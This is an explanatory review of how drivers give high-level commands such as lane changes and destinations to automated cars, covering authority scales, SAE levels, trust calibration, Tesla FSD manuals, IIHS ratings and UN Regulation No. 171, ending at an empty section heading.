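# High-level driver control of automated vehicles and its effects on trust and calibration

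## Background: directing a car without steering it

A driver of an automated car can decide what it does without steering it. The driver might press a button to change lanes, approve a route or choose an arrival time, while the car steers, brakes and accelerates. These instructions are *high-level commands*. Researchers study them because they might affect how much control drivers feel they have, how much they trust the car, and how well that trust matches what the car can do. Any of these can change without the others, so evidence about one doesn't establish the others.

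Three drivers might each overtake a slow truck on a motorway in a different way, though the manoeuvres could look identical from the truck's cab. The first, driving manually, checks the mirror, steers into the next lane, accelerates and steers back. The second presses an "overtake" button, and the car makes the same movements. The third asked the car an hour earlier to arrive by six, and does nothing when the truck appears. The software works out whether the truck will make the car late and, if so, passes it.

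In a 1985 review of models of driver behaviour, the Dutch psychologist John Michon gave these layers of driving the names that researchers still use. At the *operational* level, the driver moves the wheel and pedals in fractions of a second, mostly out of habit. At the *tactical* level, the driver chooses manoeuvres within seconds, such as overtaking, turning or giving way. At the *strategic* level, the driver plans the journey, including the destination, the route and the time it will take. The layers constrain one another. A deadline can make overtaking worthwhile, and the decision to overtake determines how the driver uses the wheel and pedals. The lower levels also affect the higher ones, since a driver who has failed to pass three trucks may give up on arriving on time.

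In 1970, McKnight and Adams divided driving much more finely, into about 1,700 subtasks. Three layers are crude by comparison, but they suit the question of what drivers command, because a high-level command is one that enters above the operational level. Some cases are borderline. A driver who sets the cruise control to 110 km/h leaves the pedal alone but still fixes the speed, which is partly a choice of how to drive and partly a way of operating the throttle.

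### Who has the last word

*Abstraction* is the layer at which a driver gives a command, and *authority* is who has the last word on an action, the driver or the car. People easily confuse the two because a driver who moves from the wheel to a button seems to be giving something up, but whether that is true depends on what the button does. In one design, the car never overtakes until the driver presses the button. In another, the car overtakes whenever its software finds a gap, and pressing the button only signals that the driver would like to overtake. Both designs use the same level of abstraction but divide authority in nearly opposite ways.

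The best-known scale of authority comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles. It sets out ten levels for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person decides everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options and then a single suggestion, which the person may ignore. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upward the computer acts alone. It always reports to the person at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its program provides for it at level 9, while at level 10 the person has no role.

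When the car is behind the truck, the middle levels of the scale matter most. At level 4, the display suggests overtaking and the driver decides whether to act. At level 5, the car overtakes only if the driver approves. At level 6, the display announces that the car will overtake in five seconds and offers a cancel button. At level 7, the car pulls out without announcing it first. If the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't respond, the car stays behind the truck at level 5 but overtakes at level 6. Writers on cars do not always distinguish these two levels. *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), a driving-simulator study, describes levels 4, 5 and 6 together as levels at which the automation acts only with the user's approval.

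Abstraction and authority make a grid, and one can find or imagine a car function for nearly every cell.

| | Driver decides | Car acts if the driver approves | Car acts unless the driver objects | Car acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Driver picks the route | Navigation offers a faster route and waits for a tap | Navigation switches route after ten seconds unless the driver cancels | Car changes route without asking |
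| Tactical | Driver orders the overtake | Display proposes the overtake and waits for a yes | Display announces the overtake and the driver can cancel it | Car overtakes |
| Operational | Driver turns the wheel | No practical example | Lane keeping assistance nudges the wheel and the driver can hold against it | Stability control brakes a single wheel in a skid |

One cell has no example because steering corrections come and go faster than a person can read a question, so a design that requires the driver's approval can only do so for manoeuvres or routes. The bottom right cell contains stability control, which acts without the driver's consent at the operational level and is ordinary equipment in cars that nobody would call automated. A single level of automation for a whole car would therefore be misleading. Du and colleagues note that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later assigned levels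 to separate functions, so a machine can rank high on carrying out an action and low on choosing it.

### What the person in the seat must do

Engineers and lawmakers mostly use another scale, which is easy to mistake for a scale of authority. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to the roles of the human and the automation. The current edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) appeared in September with new short descriptions that make the human's role clear. The formal names below come from the 2021 edition.

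- Level 2, partial driving automation: the car steers and controls its speed. The driver must supervise continually and intervene when necessary.
- Level 3, conditional driving automation: the car does all the driving under defined conditions. The person may stop watching the road but must drive again after an alert or an evident malfunction.
- Level 4, high driving automation: the conditions are still limited, but within them nobody has to take over to keep the risk down.
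- Level 5, full driving automation: the car drives under all the conditions in which a human could.

For the person in the seat, the largest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." A Level 2 driver has to notice trouble without counting on a warning. At Level 3 the person becomes what SAE International calls a fallback-ready user, who need not watch but must be able to respond. If that person fails to respond, the car may, for example, stop in its lane. At Level 4 the car must reach a safe enough state by itself, even after a complete loss of power.

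Two details of the scheme matter for research on trust. First, a level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a city street and Level 3 in a motorway jam. Second, a person's "role" is what the designers expect that person to do. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control (a Level 1 feature that keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead) still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Whether people do what their role requires therefore has to be studied empirically.

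The levels also do not specify who makes most of the driver's choices. A companion document, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2020), covers only the operational and tactical timescales of driving and excludes strategic functions such as scheduling trips and choosing destinations. An instruction such as "arrive by six" is therefore outside the scheme. Overtaking is inside it, but the level does not determine who gives the order. Passengers in a Level 4 car may read a book, for example, but the level does not determine whether they may refuse an overtake. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, all the simulated cars counted as Level 4 or above, with no need for the person to take the wheel. In one condition the car explained an action and performed it, and in another it asked for the person's approval first.

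*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the levels evolved, what other criticisms they have drawn and where they might go next. The 2021 edition of the standard lists "control" as a deprecated term, along with "autonomous" and "self-driving", because the word has too many technical, legal and everyday meanings. Someone can be "in control" of a car by holding the wheel, making the final decision on manoeuvres, bearing legal responsibility or feeling in charge. A Level 2 driver with an overtake button is legally responsible and perhaps makes the final decision on manoeuvres, but does not steer the car from one second to the next.

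### Supervising, and falling out of the loop

In *supervisory control*, a person directs and monitors an automated system that does the continuous work. Engineers developed the idea for machines in places that people could not easily reach, such as the sea bed. The supervisor plans what to do, tells the system to do it, monitors the result, and intervenes when something goes wrong. An operator of one manipulator arm from the late 1970s could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt and later run the sequence with one button. To take over, the operator pulled on the control stick. An overtake button in an automated car works in much the same way. The driver decides that a truck ahead is too slow, presses the button, watches the car pull out, and takes the wheel if a motorcycle appears in the next lane.

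The button makes it easy to give the car orders, but it does not obviously help with monitoring or intervening, where supervisors tend to fail. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes, for reasons beyond laziness. Researchers call a person *out of the loop* when they no longer follow what the system is doing and so cannot step in quickly or well. A person has *situation awareness* when they know what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next.

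*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a laboratory experiment that is directly relevant to high-level commands, although the task was not driving. Participants worked on a changing control task while the experimenters varied which parts a computer handled: generating options, selecting one, or carrying it out. People gained most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, participants recovered worse if it had been carrying out the actions for them. This is a concern for the overtake button, which also leaves carrying out the action to the automation.

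The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that choosing keeps a person alert. Participants had a lower workload and higher situation awareness when the computer selected the option, and performance suffered when human and computer generated the options jointly. One possible reason is that deciding takes attention away from watching. Experiments with drivers are needed to show whether this also applies to choosing between two lanes, since that choice is simpler and the road is in plain view.

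"Out of the loop" can also describe a feeling, which may itself affect trust. Du and colleagues cite a simulated command-and-control task in which people trusted automation more when it had less autonomy. They also cite other researchers' explanation that people feel out of the loop as autonomy grows. If that carries over to cars, giving drivers back some of the decisions should raise their trust, but higher trust would not mean they had become better supervisors.

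### Trust, reliance and the feeling of control

Lee and See (2004), in a widely used definition, describe *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. Both conditions hold in the truck example. The driver does not know for certain that the car has detected the motorcycle, and will be in a crash if it has not. Trust is not needed when the outcome is certain or nothing is at stake.

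*Reliance* is the behaviour of leaving a task to the automation. Trust makes reliance more likely, but either can occur without the other. A tired driver may let the car overtake while doubting that it will do so well, and a driver who trusts the car to overtake well may still do it manually for fun. *Over-reliance* means leaving a task to the automation when it cannot do so safely. To identify it, an observer must know the car's limits as well as what the driver is doing.

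*Perceived control* is how much drivers feel they determine what the car does, whether or not they do. It can change without any change in their authority. According to Du and colleagues, a 2016 study by Koo and colleagues found that drivers felt more in control and less anxious when the car explained what it was about to do. An explanation lets drivers anticipate the action but gives them no power to command or stop it. Drivers can also easily have authority they don't feel, as when someone who has never noticed the cancel button feels like a passenger despite having the power to veto an overtake.

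A stronger feeling of control does not necessarily increase trust, either. Trust concerns what the car will do after the driver presses the button, and pressing it gives the driver no new information about how well the sensors detect a motorcycle at dusk. Some drivers may want the button because they distrust the car's own choices. Trust can also grow without any change in control, as when a car that makes every decision itself passes trucks without incident for a month.

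*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what the automation can do and changes as its ability changes with the situation. A rise in trust does not always improve calibration, as an invented example shows. Suppose a driver expects the car to manage five overtakes in ten without help, and after a week with the overtake button expects seven. On an open motorway the car manages nine, so the driver's error has shrunk from four overtakes in ten to two, and calibration has improved. In roadworks with confusing lane markings the car manages only four, so the same rise in trust has increased the error from one to three, and the error is towards over-reliance, which is the dangerous direction. A questionnaire about trust in general would show only that trust had risen. To tell whether the button had made the driver safer, researchers would also need to know how well the car performs on each kind of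 road.

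## What cars on the road let drivers command, and what the rules require

Drivers who want a partially automated car to pass a slow truck usually use the indicator rather than a dedicated "overtake" button. In many cars, the indicator now instructs the automation as well as signalling to other traffic. Manufacturers have added many other commands, and they disagree about how much weight the automation should give a command.

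### From destinations to driving styles

Tesla sells a Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, that works on city streets as well as motorways. The chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* in the American Model S manual lists commands at both the strategic and the tactical level. The driver enters a destination, decides whether the car may use carpool lanes, and chooses whether it should pull over at the kerb on arrival or look for a space in a car park, on the street, in a driveway or at a charger. If the driver enters no destination, the car picks the most probable path or suggests somewhere to go. The driver uses the indicator to command a lane change on a multi-lane road or a turn on a city street.

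The driver also picks one of five speed profiles, which affect how fast the car goes and how often it changes lanes to gain speed. "Sloth" stays under the speed limit, "Chill" keeps to the slower lanes, "Standard" follows the flow of traffic, and "Hurry" and "Mad Max" drive faster and change lanes more. A profile is an unusual command because it makes some manoeuvres more likely without ordering any particular one. Picking Hurry, for example, makes the car more likely to pass a truck.

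Profiles, which set a driving style that the software interprets, have partly replaced a more exact command. Tesla told drivers in release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, that the scroll wheel on the steering wheel would now change the profile. The scroll wheel previously set exactly how far the car's maximum speed could differ from the speed limit.

Following distance is an older command from adaptive cruise control, where the driver typically chooses among a few gaps. The American FSD chapter lists no such setting, and the car sets the distance itself. Some cars also accept spoken requests. Tesla's voice assistant can set a destination, and in 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Li Auto introduced driving software that takes spoken instructions for manoeuvres, such as pulling over.

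Robotaxi riders have much less control. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) contrasts Tesla's system with Waymo's Level 4 cars, which operate without human drivers inside mapped areas. A Waymo rider enters a destination and can ask the car to pull over early, but cannot order a lane change or ask for a faster driving style. The rider also doesn't have to catch the car's mistakes, whereas a Tesla driver who picks Mad Max remains responsible for what the car does.

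### Who starts a lane change, and who can stop it

The manufacturers of four systems divide authority over the same manoeuvre differently. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise steer hands-free on motorways the manufacturers have mapped. BMW's motorway assistant does much the same in Europe. Tesla appears twice in the table because its American and Dutch manuals differ.

| System | What can start a lane change | How the driver can stop it |
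|---|---|---|
| FSD, American manual | The car, without asking, or the driver with the indicator | Cancel the indicator, steer or brake |
| FSD, Dutch manual | The car, without asking; the driver's indicator states a preference | Steer or brake; the indicator may not cancel it |
| GM Super Cruise | The driver with the indicator; from the 2022 model year, on some models, also the car without asking | Steer or brake |
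| Ford BlueCruise | The driver with the indicator, sometimes after a suggestion; from version 1.5, also the car without asking | Steer or brake |
| BMW motorway assistant | The driver with the indicator, or the car after the driver confirms its proposal | Withhold confirmation, steer or brake |

In BMW's unusual form of confirmation, the car proposes a lane change and the driver can accept it by looking at the door mirror. The glance is also part of the safety check, since the driver has to look there anyway. But the camera only detects where the eyes are pointed, and a driver may look straight at a motorcycle without noticing it.

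The two Tesla manuals give the indicator different roles. In the American manual, the driver uses it to "tell" the car to change lanes and can cancel the lane change by switching it off. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for the Dutch market says the driver can only indicate a "preference", and warns that the indicator may not cancel a lane change already in progress. The difference may reflect the software as well as the wording. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, cautions that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable.

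A Dutch driver who wants to stop a lane change halfway must therefore be ready to steer or brake, and either action switches FSD off. The driver can't reliably veto one overtake and keep the automation running. The driver has final authority but, awkwardly, has to return to the operational level to use it.

The American manual also tells drivers never to predict whether the car will stop at an intersection or continue through it. This is a reasonable safety warning, but it gives drivers little basis for calibrating their trust.

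### How Tesla made confirmation optional

Tesla's automatic lane changes were at first much closer to an overtake button. An older Tesla manual describes a feature that moved the car one lane each time the driver used the indicator, so crossing two lanes took two commands. In October 2018 the company released Navigate on Autopilot in the United States. It suggested lane changes on motorways to follow the route or pass slower traffic, and made each one only after the driver confirmed it with the indicator stalk.

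In April 2019 Tesla added a setting that turned off the confirmation for lane changes. With it off, the car alerted the driver and changed lanes unless the driver intervened. This moved the decision from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, while the driver's responsibility stayed the same. Tesla pointed out that drivers had already completed more than nine million suggested lane changes. But drivers had approved those lane changes and had presumably turned down some of the worst suggestions, so the total didn't show how well the system would do without their approval.

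Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, tested the update and published its objections in May 2019. It found that the car cut in too closely in front of other vehicles, sometimes passed on the right, and reacted late to vehicles coming up fast from behind. Jake Fisher, who directed the organisation's car testing, complained that the driver constantly had to stay a step ahead of a system that was supposed to help.

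These were a few testers' impressions, not a measured rate of bad lane changes. They do show why confirmation matters, because a driver who has to confirm a lane change can reject a poor one. FSD has since gone further than the 2019 option, and neither the American nor the Dutch manual requires confirmation for any lane change.

### Why American raters want the driver involved

No American authority had to approve Tesla's change in advance. As RDW explains, manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are in use. Some of the pressure on design therefore comes from outside testers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, is the most explicit of these about driver involvement.

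In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of partial automation safeguards, which cover how well a system keeps the driver engaged and guards against misuse, rather than how well it drives. IIHS rated 11 of the 14 systems poor, including BlueCruise and both Tesla systems it tested, Autopilot and an earlier version of FSD. It rated two marginal, including Super Cruise, and one acceptable, Lexus's Teammate.

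Two of the rating's criteria are about control, though much of the rating depends on how the car monitors the driver and responds when the driver stops paying attention. IIHS wants the driver to start or confirm every automated lane change. It also wants *cooperative steering*, meaning that lane centring keeps working when the driver also steers. This is a form of haptic shared control, in which driver and automation apply force to the wheel at the same time.

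The argument for cooperative steering is that it keeps drivers in the habit of steering. If lane centring switches off when a driver moves slightly to the left to give a parked lorry more room, the driver has to turn it on again, and after a few such episodes may stop touching the wheel. If the assistance continues, the driver can help steer without having to reactivate it. By this standard, FSD's design has a weakness, since its manuals list manual steering as one of the ways to disengage the system.

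IIHS similarly reasons that a driver who must decide whether to change lanes has a reason to look at the traffic. This is plausible, but IIHS grades the design and does not measure whether drivers of better-rated cars pay more attention. In the laboratory experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, participants had higher situation awareness when the computer selected the option, which is some evidence against IIHS's reasoning.

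Euro NCAP, the European consumer safety-rating programme, defines a lane change assistant in its protocol for assisted driving as a system that changes lanes when the driver initiates the change or confirms one the system has proposed. An earlier Euro NCAP protocol set out a "balance principle", under which the more a car assists the driver, the more it must do to keep the driver engaged.

### UN Regulation No. 171

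In Europe an authority has to approve a system before drivers can use it. The main regulation for Level 2 systems is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect in September 2024. It comes from UNECE, the United Nations commission through which governments agree on common vehicle standards. ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way* reports that the new regulation dropped a limit in Regulation No. 79, an older rule that allowed lane-changing systems only on motorways.

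Regulation No. 171 distinguishes manoeuvres by who initiates them. In a *driver-initiated* overtake, the driver orders the manoeuvre without a prompt from the car. The car may begin only when it is safe, but it does not have to make sure the overtake is legal.

In a *driver-confirmed* manoeuvre, the car proposes the overtake. It must have a justifiable reason, show the driver a specific visual signal and allow enough time for an answer. If the driver doesn't answer, the car stays behind the truck. Even if the driver approves, the car must check before moving that the other lane is clear and that the reason for the overtake still exists. If the truck has meanwhile taken an exit, the car must cancel the manoeuvre.

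In a *system-initiated* manoeuvre, the car only has to give the driver enough notice to react, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale rather than level 5. In exchange, manufacturers must also design the system to follow national traffic rules when it starts a manoeuvre. The driver remains responsible in all three cases.

The original regulation also forbids the car to start any manoeuvre while it is warning the driver to pay attention. Its drafters cautioned that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it always to work and to supervise it less over time. They also acknowledged that driver monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

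At first the regulation had no detailed requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres, only a place for them marked "Reserved". Two sets of amendments have since widened it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), the 01 series introduced provisions for system-initiated manoeuvres and for systems that skip the usual requests to hold the wheel. Governments adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026). ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that under the amended rules a car may overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on all other roads.

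The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, opposes this change. Its automation specialist, Mütze, argued in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that both features should be prohibited in Level 2 cars until scientists agree that they are safe. One objection is that drivers would be responsible for collisions caused by manoeuvres they had not made.

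Some governments had doubts too. In January 2026, at the UN working party that prepared the amendments, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the reply was that each new series of amendments added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data. Norway also feared that the extended rules might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. The working party adopted the draft at the same session.

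Regulators took longer to address the case of a driver who stops paying attention halfway through a lane change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a British proposal from May 2026 that would have manufacturers describe what the car does in that case. As summarised, the proposal would not require the car to respond in any particular way.

### FSD comes to Europe

Tesla's FSD system did not fit these rules, so the company applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. In *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for the application, Tesla asked for five exemptions from the 01 series. The exemptions would let FSD start manoeuvres without requiring the driver's hands on the wheel, both on motorways and on other roads. FSD could also corner harder than the regulation allows and, in certain cases, exceed the detected speed limit to match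 the surrounding traffic. It could start manoeuvres regardless of what the monitoring system had detected about the driver.

That last request matters most for the driver's authority. If the car reaches the truck while the driver is looking at a phone and a warning is on the display, the original regulation requires the car to stay in its lane. With the exemption, it may pull out even though the driver, who has the power to object, has just been found inattentive.

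Tesla supported the request with data from 513 million lane changes in North America. Only 2.5% of them came within seven seconds after a warning from the monitoring system, which Tesla takes as evidence that drivers are highly attentive. That is still almost 13 million lane changes, and the figure excludes any inattention the camera missed. Tesla also reported that in over 90% of lane changes in Europe, drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed the line. Those drivers were in Tesla's engineering vehicles, however, and ordinary owners may behave differently.

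RDW tested FSD for more than a year and a half and approved it for the Netherlands in April 2026. Dutch drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, and sensors check their eyes and whether their hands are available. According to the Dutch manual, drivers must also watch a tutorial and pass a short quiz before using the system. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, considers the main novelty to be that FSD does not need the driver's continuous physical participation. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC objected that FSD appeared to go beyond even the 02 series, then still a draft. The exemption for city streets supports this objection, since the 02 series requires hands on the wheel there.

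Other countries can accept the Dutch approval individually, but EU-wide approval requires a vote by the member states. Germany's transport minister backed it in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*), and Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. By Prior's count in late November, 12 of the 27 member states supported approval after Italy's endorsement, three fewer than needed (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). The committee may vote on 15 December 2026 (ETSC, 2026, *Q&A*). Matta (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD* that the European Commission still wants changes because of safety concerns.

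Drivers may have to stop an automated car from breaking traffic rules. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Belgian road test in which the road-safety group Johanna.be drove FSD through 30 km/h zones and six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists. FSD repeatedly tried to overtake them, and several times the driver had to abort the manoeuvre. Six streets are a small sample, and the testers also found that the car often gave way to cyclists and pedestrians without being forced to. But the car started the overtaking manoeuvres itself, and under Regulation No. 171, systems should be designed to follow traffic rules in such manoeuvres.

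Speed was a more widespread problem. In 55% of the 30 km/h zones, FSD averaged 44 km/h, and in 90% of them it displayed the wrong limit. In November 2026 RDW approved a reduction in how far FSD may exceed speed limits in Europe, from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In a 30 km/h zone, that lowers the highest permitted speed from 45 to 33 km/h, provided the car detects the limit correctly. The Dutch manual defines the driver's speed offset relative to the limit the car detects. If the new cap works in the same way, a car that detects a limit of 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone could still drive at 55, and the driver would have to notice and slow it down.

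## Theoretical reasons why high-level control could help or harm

IIHS wants drivers to stay involved in every lane change, while the amended UN rules let the car overtake without the driver's approval. Whether drivers lose anything when their approval is no longer needed depends on how making a decision affects a person. Psychologists and engineers had theories about this long before cars that could change lanes were sold, and most of those theories come from factories and cockpits. Each theory is a chain of steps, and its conclusion doesn't carry over to cars if any step fails there.

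### Deciding as a cure for passive watching

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including watching for rare faults and taking over when one occurs. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens.

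Automation also makes taking over harder. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with few adjustments, but that skill fades with disuse, and a former expert who has mostly been watching may overshoot the target and swing back and forth around it. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for it, whereas a driver who looks up to find a motorcycle in the next lane has a few seconds. *Ironies of Automation* described these problems in control rooms more than forty years ago, and they still occur elsewhere. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum", in which, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, people know less about the situation and are less likely to be able to take over.

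If merely watching dulls attention, a driver who decides every few minutes whether to pass a truck should stay more alert than one who decides nothing. This would work only if deciding makes the driver actively take in the traffic, the driver notices what could go wrong as a result, and the effect lasts until the next decision.

The first step has some laboratory support. When an expert system automated a navigation task, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the system failed. They probably lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing of information, and the size of the loss depended heavily on how much control they kept. But the thirty participants in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* were more aware of the situation when the computer did the selecting, so even this step is in doubt. The last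 step may depend on the road. On an empty motorway at night, half an hour could pass between trucks, which is as long as Bainbridge thinks anyone can stay attentive.

An overtake button also exercises only some of a driver's skills. It gives practice in judging gaps and speeds, but not in steering away from hazards.

### Delegating in as much detail as the driver likes

High-level control could give drivers more say in what an automated vehicle does than an on switch alone, without making them specify every movement, which might be as much work as driving. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman proposed an intermediate approach based on how people delegate to other people. They suggested that a supervisor should be able to hand over tasks at various levels of detail, using a task model shared with the machine. They expected this flexibility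 to improve situation awareness and performance and to balance the supervisor's workload.

This form of delegation is modelled on a sports team's playbook. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, explains it with the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. Calling the play is quick and leaves the players many ways to carry it out. The captain can narrow the options by telling four players which routes to run, but each extra instruction takes time and effort. Similarly, a driver behind a truck could tell the car to overtake, or to overtake only after the van behind has passed. Conduct-by-Wire, a design in which the driver picks manoeuvres for the car to perform, offers a small playbook.

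Miller's claim about trust is mostly about calibration. A supervisor who gives an instruction can compare the result with it and perhaps work out what went wrong. If a driver tells the car to wait for a van and it pulls out in front of the van, the car has plainly failed, and the driver can ask whether it misunderstood the instruction or didn't detect the van. When a car changes lanes without being told to, the driver may not know whether an odd move was a mistake or part of a sensible plan.

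Drivers who give high-level commands leave much unsaid, and the car may misinterpret what they want. A football captain doesn't have to tell players everything they must not do, because they share the conventions of football and of society. Miller calls this shared background a "backplane" and concedes that machines have only fragments of one, so even a moderately complex system will sometimes carry out an order in an unexpected way. For example, a car told to overtake might break the speed limit to do so. In *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) also argues that automation can't save people mental work if they have to be aware of everything it does. Delegation therefore can't give a driver the full oversight that Level 2 demands.

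The saving may also be smaller in a car. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports experiments in which participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, manual control or both. Someone directing eight robots needs high-level commands much more than a driver who has one car and already knows how to steer it.

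### Trust, self-confidence and the option to correct

Whether people use automation depends on their trust in it and their confidence in their own ability to do the task by hand. Lee and Moray used these two quantities to model the choice between manual and automatic control. In the simplest version of this idea, people hand over a task when their trust exceeds their self-confidence.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested the account with people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much they used three automatic controllers. The fit is close partly because the model includes individual biases. There is less evidence beyond such experiments. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty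 on automation use* refers to only a small body of research on automation that people can switch on and off. In that research, the combination of trust and self-confidence affected whether people used the automation, but the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not. If drivers are similar, their reliance may depend more on their trust and self-confidence than on the car's ability.

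A way to correct the car changes the comparison, as an invented example shows. A driver thinks the car would handle 90 of 100 difficult overtakes well and that a manual attempt would succeed in 95, and so drives manually. The manufacturer then adds a way to correct the car during an overtake, and the driver expects to catch six of its ten mistakes. Together they should manage 96, so the driver now leaves overtaking to the car. More generally, let *p* be the proportion of overtakes the car handles well, *q* the proportion the driver handles well, and *c* the proportion of the car's mistakes that the driver catches. Ignoring effort, relying on the car is the better choice when

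*p* + *c*(1 − *p*) > *q*.

The driver's reliance has risen although trust in the car, *p*, is still 90%. Whether the choice is wise depends on *c*. If the driver actually catches only two mistakes in ten, the driver and car together manage 92 overtakes, which is worse than driving manually. The driver would then be over-relying on the car because they misjudged their own ability to catch its mistakes. Bainbridge's account of fading skills suggests that *c* may shrink the longer the driver relies on the car.

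The option to correct might raise trust as well. In *EMMI*, the plan of a German project on trust in highly automated cars, Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022) cite research in which people trusted automation more when they could overrule it, even if they never did. People learn nothing about the car from an override they never use, so there is no reason to expect trust gained this way to be better calibrated. Oetermann and colleagues also warn that overriding can threaten safety, because people who have been out of the loop may do it badly. They instead propose indirect commands to give passengers back a feeling of control.

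### Choosing a manoeuvre without checking it

Plant managers traditionally dealt with inattentive operators by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." An overtake button could likewise fail to keep drivers attentive if pressing it becomes a habit.

Even a driver who chooses carefully, rather than out of habit, can miss a failure. Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the things they look at as part of the task, but may be as poor as anyone else at noticing changes elsewhere. To decide whether to pass a truck, a driver has to look at the truck's speed and the gap in the next lane, but doesn't have to watch how the car holds its line ten seconds later. The driver may feel busy and involved throughout while checking the plan rather than how the car carries it out.

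Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it, and Bainbridge warned that the fault may then go unnoticed until it is beyond control. For instance, a car that steers against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre would keep going straight, and a driver with no hands on the wheel would feel nothing until the correction was no longer enough. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A silent failure during an overtake gives the driver no such warning, and having chosen the manoeuvre does not make the failure easier to notice.

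This argument fits the results of *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which found that people recovered less well from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions. The argument would be wrong for cars if ordering a manoeuvre made drivers monitor it until it was finished. That is quite possible, and laboratory work on other tasks can't rule it out.

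### The price of asking

A car that prompts the driver for decisions adds to the driver's work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. Bainbridge also argues that people react more slowly when following advice than when they work out a sequence of actions themselves. A driver who has already seen that the next lane is clear gains little from a display that proposes moving into it, and must look away from the road to read the proposal.

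Requests could also lower trust. In experiments with a simulated process plant, people based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it, even if overall performance was unaffected. A driver may take "Overtake now?" as a courtesy or as a sign that the car can't judge the situation by itself. A driver who is asked at every truck, even on a clear road in daylight, might reasonably conclude that the car isn't very capable.

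Lower trust need not be bad, however. Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it, and Level 2 drivers are supposed to monitor theirs. The effect on calibration depends on when the car prompts the driver. If the prompts come mainly in roadworks and heavy rain, where the car performs worse, the driver can learn from them where to be careful. The driver can't learn this if the car gives a prompt every time, and trust may then fall equally where the car performs well and where it performs poorly.

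### Feeling in control while doing little

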